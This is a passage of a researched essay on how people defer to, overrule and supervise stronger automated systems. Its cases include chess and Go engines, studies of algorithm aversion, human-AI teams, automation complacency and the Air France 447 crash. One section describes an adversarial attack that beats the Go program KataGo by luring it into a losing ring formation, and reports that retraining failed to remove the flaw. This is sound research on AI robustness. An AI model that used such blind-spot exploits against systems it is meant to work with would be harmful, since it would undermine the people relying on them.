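Vincent Keymer, a German grandmaster in the world's top 20, said that "engines cannot be corrected anymore by human players". Players can still reject an engine's line because it doesn't suit them or is too complicated to remember.

### The engine's evaluation becomes the standard

Anicker followed the change through about 271 hours of commentary on world championships and the tournaments that lead to them, from 2013 to 2024. In 2013 the commentators worked without engines because they wanted to give a human view of the games. Any viewer with a computer could see at once when they were wrong. From 2014, broadcasts showed a bar beside the board indicating how far the engine's evaluation favoured White or Black. The bar doesn't show the best move, so the commentators still have to work out why one side stands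 better. When the bar contradicts them, they usually withdraw or soften what they have just said.

They also learned to qualify their praise. When they like a move the engine rates poorly, they call it good "practically speaking" (24 times in the transcripts) or "from a human point of view" (5 times). These counts are small for 2.2 million words, so they illustrate the habit but don't measure how common it is.

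Websites now give each game an "accuracy" score, which shows how closely the players' moves matched the engine's choices. A "blunder" is a move that sharply lowers the engine's evaluation. The strongest player is therefore also the standard for judging everyone else's play. A new version of the engine can evaluate a position differently, and the same human move then gets a different score. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, said at a tenth-anniversary event in Seoul that even AI had not yet found the right answer to Go (Kim, 2026, *"Father of AlphaGo" Hassabis*).

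Professional players had little choice about using engines, whether or not they liked them. A player who prepares without one may face an opponent who has memorised a surprise 18 moves into the game. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of pressure in business, where each firm hands decisions to AI because its rivals do.

Players can accept an engine's estimate of how much weaker a move is than the best one and still decide to play it. Engines evaluate moves against the best replies, which human opponents don't always find. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, describes a 2024 game in which the 18-year-old Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu chose an opening move that engines had long rated as inferior. His opponent could not rely on preparation, and lost. Bilalić and colleagues found in 2024 that elite players had become less precise in recent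 years, and Anicker suspects that they were deliberately choosing moves like this.

### What players have learned from programs

People trained with chess computers long before the machines were good enough to defer to. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the computers' effect using data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Home chess computers went on sale in the West in the late 1970s, but a shortage of microchips kept them out of the Soviet Union (INSEAD Knowledge). The researchers could therefore compare the period when only Western players had the computers with the period when Soviet players had them too.

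Gaessler and Piezunka found that access to a chess computer improved people's results, mainly by giving them an opponent when human partners were scarce. But they also found that players who trained with computers didn't learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them.

In Go, players can train with programs much stronger than any person. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee wondered whether the moves he had known were the right ones, and said he had to study more. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined whether professionals as a group had improved. They used KataGo to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, including only the first 60 moves of each game.

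For each position, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after its own move and after the move the professional played. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gave 49%, the professional scored 97.

The quality of players' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and strong programs became available. The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and found that it came earlier after the programs arrived. The table sums the study's estimates, with ordinary moves before superhuman AI set at zero.

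| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves used to be worse on average than familiar ones, but the difference has almost disappeared. The gains look small because they are averaged across moves, and most professional moves were already good.

Several tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that the players did more than memorise KataGo's openings. About 40% of all the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, and the improvement remained when the researchers excluded these. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Players also replied better immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice, when a memorised sequence would not have helped.

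These tests make it unlikely that the professionals were only copying, but they may still have copied a good deal. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the first choice of another program. Because all the professionals got the programs at about the same time, there is also no comparison group like the Soviet players.

*How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026), an essay by a Go teacher, disputes the result. The teacher analysed the same data and concluded that all the improvement comes before move 60, where people can imitate memorised moves, and that play in the decisive later part of the game is no better. Shin and colleagues had left out the later moves because learning from AI seemed to be concentrated in the early ones, so the two sides agree about where the gains are but disagree about whether they show understanding. One reader replied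 that the opening may just be where people can learn the most from programs.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of professionals after AlphaGo, found that observing a program's reasoning seems to improve human decisions. A Go player can see which continuations the program considered and how it rated them. The program doesn't explain its choices in words, though, and professionals say that they often can't either. A top player told Kim that the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension" and that learning from it mostly means developing a gut feeling, according to the extracts in Matovic's thread. A chess commentator at the 2024 world championship described a similar disconnect between a player's preparation and his own understanding, because "your assistant, the computer, is far, far too strong for you".

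Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo chooses the same move as AI more than 37% of the time. Shin and colleagues found a rate of 40% for all professionals since 1950, most of whom had never seen a strong program. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, but a match rate alone can't show that someone is copying AI.

Shin Jin-seo says that everyone now studies with AI and that he tried to become more like it. He also thinks players should not give up their own style, according to Asia Today's *Ten years of AlphaGo*. Ryu Dong-wan, who trains about 30 young hopefuls in Seoul, worries more about beginners. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *The future of Korean Go in the AI era*, he said that children who always get the answer quickly may lose the ability to think for themselves. One of his pupils, aged 17, described AI's moves as model answers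 that nobody can fully understand. She and Ryu both use the program but are wary of relying on it.

### A flaw in superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an amateur could beat KataGo, a top Go program, though it had seemed safe to assume that none could. They trained a second program to find ways of beating KataGo, and it discovered a trick that a person could learn.

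In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. The attacker places a small group of stones, lures the program into building a ring around it, and then surrounds the ring from outside. The program does not defend the ring in time, so it loses the ring and usually the game.

One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used the trick to beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, without computer help during the games. Both programs searched deeply enough before each move that top professionals can't normally beat them. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on a popular Go server. He beat that program after giving it a nine-stone head start, too.

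In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo won a series against KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones. He had said beforehand that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He is right about Go as people normally play it, but there is a trick that can beat the program by leading it into positions that normal games almost never reach.

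A program's average strength is therefore a poor guide to how it will do when someone else chooses the positions. In the invoice office, the clerk might find only one error in 10,000 ordinary invoices, but a fraudster who discovers a kind of invoice the program always misreads can send only that kind. The measured error rate was correct only for the old mix of invoices. Checking more ordinary invoices wouldn't have revealed the problem, just as years of normal games had not revealed the ring.

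People find these positions easy, so even a player much weaker than KataGo could have overruled it successfully there if he had looked at the board and not only at the evaluation. But a player who overruled KataGo in general would do far worse than one who always followed it, so checking helps only if the player knows where the program is weak.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the flaw by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. The researchers adapted their attacking program to the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65% of the games. After the developer added positions from that attack too, a new variant of the attack won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was examining 16 times as many positions. The original attack had won more often against the unrepaired program, so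 the extra training may have made such attacks harder, but it didn't eliminate them.

This changes little for most players, who use KataGo to study ordinary games where nobody is trying to build a ring. Their trust in it is reasonable there, but it would be a poor reason to use the program where an opponent could exploit its mistakes.

### Who may play

The institutions of both games have kept competition between humans. Chess organisers ban engines during ordinary play, and FIDE, the international chess federation, forbids players to have phones at the venue unless the arbiter allows it. Large chess websites use software to check for moves suspiciously like an engine's, and close the accounts of players they believe have cheated. Officials now look for players getting help from machines, the reverse of Kasparov's suspicion in 1997 that a human was helping the machine.

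Enforcement is harder because everyone studies with the same programs. An honest professional may play 15 perfect moves from memory, so a close match with the engine proves little by itself. In 2018 the referee of an online European team championship in Go disqualified a player whose moves resembled a program's more closely online than in person. The evidence was circumstantial and poorly presented, and the organisers cleared him after his team appealed. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, written by a Go teacher, suggests that the case taught organisers not to bother with enforcement.

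The same teacher worked at an online Go school whose practice league had no ratings or prizes. The teacher estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and one in ten did so habitually. Most of those who confessed had not planned to cheat. They got stuck on a difficult move with the program already running on a second screen. They also said they had stayed in control and were using AI to express their own ideas.

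This is one teacher's estimate for one school, based partly on spotting moves that looked too good. Still, the teacher is describing people who deferred to a machine when they had nothing to win and the whole point was to practise. The teacher adds that people who review a suspicious game often use an AI themselves. After seeing its analysis, they find the suspicious move natural and conclude that a person could have played it. When this happens, the reviewers' reliance on AI weakens their oversight.

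Simple barriers worked better than appeals to fairness. According to the teacher, cheating almost stopped when online tournaments required players to be on camera, although a determined cheat could easily have got round the camera. That makes sense if most of those who cheated did so because it was convenient.

### Why games are a favourable case

Deferring to a chess or Go program does little damage when the program is wrong, because the player only loses a game and can play another the next day. The result is clear, usually within hours, so players soon learn how good the program's advice is. The program is built to win, which is exactly what the player wants from it, and that goal doesn't change. Career advice has none of these advantages, since a mistake can waste years, the result may never be clear, and the person may want something different by the time it arrives.

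Unlike most work, games also have a reason to keep people, because spectators want to see a person struggle, make mistakes and recover. Far fewer follow matches between engines. In The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it*, Lee said that every move in the history of Go had expressed a player's personality and emotions, and that the human game could continue. Chess has attracted larger audiences and more prize money since engines became unbeatable, partly because the evaluation bar helps beginners follow the game.

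Anicker warns against expecting the same in other fields. A chess federation can ban the stronger programs and still offer what its audience wants, but a hospital that banned a more accurate diagnostic program to keep its doctors in charge would give its patients worse care.

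## Statistical formulas that predict better than experts

Being outperformed doesn't by itself lead people to defer. Chess and Go professionals began using programs within a few years of losing to them. But many psychologists and others who predict people's behaviour for a living kept relying on their own judgement, despite evidence since the 1950s that simple formulas can predict it better.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

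In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical and statistical methods of making predictions from information about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as one that relies on informal thought and sometimes on discussion with colleagues. The statistical, or mechanical, method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation.

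Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend. In the clinical method, the members read his file, discuss it and form a view. In the statistical method, a clerk enters facts from the same file, such as his age and number of convictions, into an equation that researchers fitted to the records of earlier prisoners.

Meehl reviewed 20 studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better than the people, according to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Much later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of studies of human health and behaviour in a meta-analysis, which covered 136 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues' count. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending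 on the analysis. Formulas still beat the experts far more often than the reverse.

People seem to be good at collecting relevant facts but worse at combining them. For example, an interviewer may notice that an applicant is evasive but give that impression far too much weight.

### Why professionals resisted

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account that Meehl's fellow clinical psychologists responded to his conclusion with "hostility and disbelief". Writers have since suggested many reasons for such resistance. Professionals may think that a formula cannot learn from experience or account for what makes a person different, or they may find it dehumanizing to reduce someone to a score. Some may want perfect forecasts and reject a formula because it is known to make mistakes.

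Dietvorst and colleagues point out that most of these explanations rested on anecdotes. They mention one exception, a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. They also cite research showing that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who expect this have a reason to avoid a formula even if they believe it is more accurate.

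### When it helps to overrule a better formula

Many professionals want to use a formula but keep the right to overrule it. This is hard to do well, as an invented example shows. An expert and a formula answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The formula is right 95% of the time and the expert 80%. Their errors are independent, so the expert is equally likely to be wrong whether the formula is right or wrong.

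| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formula right | 760 | 190 |
| Formula wrong | 40 | 10 |

The expert and the formula disagree on 230 of the 1,000 questions, and the formula is right on 190 of those, or about 83%. If the expert overrules the formula whenever they disagree, the number of correct answers falls from 950 to 800. If she overrules it on 30 of the disagreements chosen at random, she corrects about 5 answers and spoils about 25. She improves on the formula only if she can tell which of its answers are wrong. For instance, if she is right in 20 of the 30 cases, the total rises by 10.

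To recognize an exception, an expert usually needs information that the formula lacks. In Meehl's example, an equation predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who hears that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Experts, however, tend to see exceptions where there are none. An expert who has only the same information as the formula may also make the same mistakes. If she made the same 50 mistakes as the formula and 150 others, their answers would differ only on those 150 questions, and the formula would be right on all of them.

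If the formula improves to 99% accuracy, the two still disagree on 206 questions, almost as many as before, but the expert is right on only 8 of them instead of 40. She would hardly notice the improvement from the number of disagreements. If she kept overruling the formula as often without choosing her cases better, she would do more harm than before.

Judges in parts of the United States see a score that estimates a defendant's risk and decide whether to follow it. Their decisions are hard to evaluate because when a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody learns what he would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed a way to estimate how well judges make bail decisions. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of those judges chose no better than random. The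 other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events, than the other judges did.

Judges who overrule a risk score may have goals other than accurate prediction. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. This leniency was a mistake by the standard of prediction, but the judges may have been applying a principle that the score left out. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. The scores changed who received long sentences but did not clearly reduce reoffending, and judges appeared to use them less over time.

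### People who have seen a formula make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people lose confidence in a formula more quickly than in a person. In their first study, 361 participants in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how successful real students had been, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

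The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions and how the students had actually done. Another made 15 predictions and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then had to choose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students. They earned $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

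Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by relying on the model, compared with $1.38 by relying on themselves. But those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Their average confidence in the model was about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 3.1 among the others. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

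The same thing happened when 410 people, and then another 1,036, ranked U.S. states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when 354 participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions before choosing, and for 83% of them the model had been more accurate. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, people who had seen the model do better were still significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

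The admissions model was not very good, however. Its average error was about 23 percentiles, and fewer than two in ten of its predictions earned the dollar. Participants reasonably thought less of it after seeing this, but they were wrong to fall back on predictions that were worse. The airline model was much better, missing by about 4 ranks out of 50, but it still erred often enough for people to notice. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage would win people over, for example if every prediction were exactly right.

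Their result may therefore not apply to a system that is wrong once in a thousand times. The students with the rigged calculator kept using it after doubting one of its answers, perhaps because they had years of experience with calculators that worked. The participants in the forecasting studies, by contrast, had seen only 10 or 15 predictions, most of them visibly off.

In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This could help firms that are reluctant to use better methods. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors. But the finding also means that a little control can make people rely on a system much more while giving them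 little power to correct it.

### People who take a formula's advice

Logg and colleagues asked a different question. They gave people advice, told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, and measured how far each group followed it. The advice was identical. Their measure, weight on advice, is

*(second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds". Someone who first guessed 143 and then revised it to 152 moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, and so gave the advice a weight of 45%. Ignoring the advice gives 0% and adopting it gives 100%.

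| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Predict songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 38% | 26% |

The researchers expected the dating result to surprise many colleagues, so they asked 119 academics, recruited largely through a society for research on judgement, to predict it. On average, the academics expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

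Another experiment, with 403 participants, reused the airline task without showing anyone how well the model had done. 88% chose to let the model determine their pay when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% did when the alternative was their own. These results are compatible with the earlier studies, where people also either preferred the model or were indifferent until they saw it make mistakes. People seem to start out fairly trusting and to lose confidence when they see errors.

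Even so, participants followed the algorithm less than they should have. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's estimates. An average of 314 guesses is nearly always better than one person's guess, so participants would have done best to adopt it outright, but they gave it a weight of only 34%. They gave another person's advice even less weight, so the study shows algorithm appreciation but not complete deference.

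Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people recruited online with 70 professionals who worked in U.S. national security, many of whom made forecasts in their jobs. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and then the chances of three events, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The lay people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals relied little on either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm.

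The evidence that they discounted the advice is stronger than the evidence that doing so hurt their accuracy, which rests on only three events. The advice was badly wrong on one of these, giving a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack in 2016. One did so three days before the year ended.

Professionals may also accept some of an algorithm's recommendations and reject others. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, a paper on financial technology, AI advice not to invest changed experts' evaluations significantly, but advice to invest did not. The experts believed that AI could apply explicit criteria, and failing one of these is enough to rule out an investment. They thought that recommending an investment also required knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. They reassessed the investment themselves only when the AI advised investing.

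### What people prefer a machine to do

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to try to explain why people sometimes favour AI and sometimes avoid it. It proposed that people prefer AI to a human only if they see the AI as more capable and also think the task doesn't call for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by an effect size of 0.27, measured as in the calculator research. Otherwise they preferred the human by 0.50. Roughly, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than one to a human 58% of the time when both conditions held and 36% of the time otherwise.

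In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explained that people like to think of themselves as unique and often see AI as impersonal. They tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, but they resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to consider their own circumstances.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the studies at the median for each of the two conditions to show how they combine. A positive number means people preferred AI.

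| Perceived capability of AI | Personal treatment less necessary | Personal treatment more necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| Lower | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Higher capability goes with a shift of 0.90 in favour of AI for impersonal tasks, but a difference of only 0.04 for personal ones. If people respond to improvements over time as they respond to differences in capability across tasks, better systems will make them more favourable to AI for fraud detection but have little effect on whether they want a human therapist.

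That condition is very uncertain. The analysis compared different tasks and didn't track opinions of one task as the technology improved. Its newest articles date from 2022, so it offers little evidence about chatbots that hold long conversations and remember what a user has told them. People who feel that a machine understands their situation might stop seeing personal treatment as something only a human can give.

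People may also judge AI advice differently when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. Bystanders showed no significant preference, while those who had to decide generally preferred human advice, though less so when the decision felt remote from their own lives. For example, people rated AI-written health plans as highly as human-written ones when they didn't have to adopt them, but were more likely to adopt a plan a human had recommended.

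As a system becomes more capable, bystanders could therefore rate it more highly while the people who must decide whether to use it remain reluctant. A survey about whether AI gives good financial advice may overestimate how many people would follow that advice with their own savings.

### Is the reluctance shrinking?

Another meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), combined 287 effects from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to a human doing the same task, by 0.15. Acceptance was higher in more recent publications, rising by an estimated 0.02 per year after allowing for differences in the systems, tasks and participants. At that rate, the average reluctance would disappear in seven or eight years.

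The trend is a weak basis for a forecast because it compares different studies by year of publication, and the tasks researchers study change along with public opinion. But Li and colleagues also found that perceived capability mattered more than any other feature of a system they examined. Acceptance was 0.475 higher when participants saw the AI as more capable than people, though only 21 of the 287 effects came from such cases. If people come to see AI as more capable at most tasks, their reluctance could fade faster than the yearly trend suggests.

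Other changes would work against this. People were less willing to accept AI that carries out a task than AI that only advises, by 0.335, equal to almost 17 years of the upward trend. They were also less willing to accept AI in tasks that involve moral judgement or private information. If companies offer more systems that act for their users, average acceptance could stay the same or fall while people grow more comfortable with any given use. The estimates also cover initial acceptance and don't show whether people keep checking a system after they accept it.

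### Why a human in the loop can make results worse

If people follow a better system too little, their involvement should make results worse than the system would achieve alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this with 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together.

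The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than the people alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that one research team ran with the same kind of participants and equally accurate AI.

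| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who could recognize birds could presumably also tell when the AI had misidentified one. Those judging hotel reviews were little better than chance, so they had no good way to decide when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this explanation, which fits the worked example above, where the expert needed to recognize the exceptions. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems the researchers examined.

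Explaining the AI's recommendation or showing its confidence did not significantly change the results, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep people useful as reviewers just by telling them more about the machine's reasoning. The kind of task mattered more. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of answers. They seemed to do somewhat better when people created something, such as a text or an image, but there were only 34 such effects and the gain was not statistically significant.

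The experiments may not represent how people work with AI outside the laboratory. They also predate the strongest current systems, but that makes the finding more important. As AI improves, there will be fewer tasks where a person adds something and more where giving a person the last word makes the average result worse.

More human intervention is therefore not always safer, if "safer" means fewer mistakes. A hospital or bank that required staff to review and revise every recommendation from a system more accurate than they are could end up with more errors, and it would also pay for the reviews. The same problem arises for radiologists who use diagnostic software.

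Overruling a formula can still be worthwhile when it lowers average accuracy, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. In the worked example, the expert who overruled the formula 30 times at random corrected 5 answers and spoiled 25. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs $100, but one of the five she corrected would have cost $10,000. Her corrections save $10,400 and her new mistakes cost $2,500, so she saves $7,900 overall despite making 20 more errors than the formula. She could do this deliberately rather than by luck if she could concentrate on cases where a mistake would be very expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues compared measures such as accuracy and quality, so their averages would not show this kind of benefit.

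People can also oversee a system without having the last word on each case. A bank, for example, could let a formula decide ordinary loans, check a random sample every month and stop using the formula if the error rate rose. The meta-analysis did not compare case-by-case review with the audits and automatic limits that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Only three of its experiments divided a task in advance, giving some parts to people and others to the AI. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on.

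## Automation in aircraft and cars

A pilot has to notice an autopilot failure while the aircraft is still flying, and a driver may have only seconds to notice one, whereas a bank that uses a formula to decide on loans can audit its decisions at the end of the month. Designers of aircraft and cars have often kept a person at the controls to watch the automation and take over if it fails, but that job can become harder as the automation improves.

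### Why good automation is hard to supervise

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. This usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from aircraft.

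Suppose an operator works 230 eight-hour shifts a year and checks a gauge once a minute, and the system fails once a year. He checks the gauge about 110,000 times a year and finds one fault. From all the other checks, he learns that he didn't need to look. He also has paperwork to finish and colleagues to talk to, so his attention moves to them.

Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had worked acceptably for a long time. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

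Meanwhile, the operator's skill fades. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and he can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or he misjudged his last adjustment. He also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing, which operators who ran plants by hand used to get by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. And he takes over only when something is wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

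An operator has little basis for judging whether a computer's decision is right if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than he does. Bainbridge called checking such decisions "an impossible task". Railway signallers face the same difficulty when they have to take their automation's competence on "faith".

Not everyone relaxes around automation, though. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She linked this to the importance of skill, which gives workers status and the confidence that they could take over if needed.

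Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. She also warned that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the experience of the first ones, who had once run the plants by hand. She argued from earlier studies and didn't test the whole sequence from rare failures to lost skill.

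### Testing whether people stop checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor automation. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

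For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those with the changing one.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. They could watch the system, at least for half an hour, but did it badly when other tasks competed for their attention, as happens normally in a cockpit.

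This experiment compared systems of constant reliability with systems whose reliability changed, and some of the constant ones were poor. It suggests that people stop checking when a machine behaves the same way for a while, even if it isn't especially good, though people often cite it as proof that reliable machines make people careless. Designers can't easily use this finding to keep people alert. Bainbridge had already warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would then stop trusting it.

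In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had 193 people choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from a program that was correct either 65% or 90% of the time. People with the more reliable program decided faster and more accurately, and trusted it more. They were also more likely to accept its advice when it was wrong.

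Some participants also saw how the program had calculated its scores. This stopped people with the 65% program from rejecting good advice too often, but it did not stop people with the 90% program from accepting bad advice, perhaps because they no longer checked the calculation closely enough to find the mistakes.

People can miss a larger share of a more reliable machine's errors and still miss fewer errors in total, because the machine makes fewer. The 65% program was unreliable on 42 of the 120 missions and the 90% program on 12. If people overlooked a quarter of the problems with the 65% program and half of those with the 90% program, they would miss about 10 with the first and 6 with the second.

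In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and found complacency in both experts and novices when they had several things to do at once, as in the 1993 experiment. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

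Why people's attention drifts is less certain. One explanation is that they trust the machine and let their minds wander. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this with 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, who supervised an autopilot steering a drone around obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 40% of cases on one day and 7% on another. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a question on a second screen about what they had been thinking.

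Volunteers trusted the 7% version more, but their minds wandered just as often with the other. They reported thoughts unrelated to the task 30% of the time in the first ten minutes and 47% of the time in the last ten. If this holds generally, people's attention drifts during a long, monotonous watch even when they know the machine is bad.

With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. An autopilot that errs in 7% of cases is also far less reliable than anything an airline would use, so the result doesn't show what happens when failures are years apart. Mind-wandering is also only one reason people stop checking. The people in the 1993 experiment were busy with other parts of the flight.

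*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, an earlier review by the same researchers (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), describes a simulator study of pilots preparing to land. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots tended to think about unrelated matters instead of using the time it gave them to plan the rest of the flight.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the aircraft had been cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot switched itself off. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand.

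One of them took control at once and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The ice cleared within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

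According to the BEA, neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. The automation did the routine flying and handed over control in unusual conditions, which the pilots had little practice handling. Bainbridge had described a very similar problem 26 years earlier.

The crash is weaker evidence about complacency, because the pilots noticed immediately that the autopilot had disconnected. They struggled to understand what happened next, and the aircraft's stall warning made this harder. The warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept as valid, and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

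### What aviation changed

The BEA recommended that regulators require regular exercises in manual flying, including recovery from stalls at high altitude. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in normal operations. That year it also adopted a rule requiring airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

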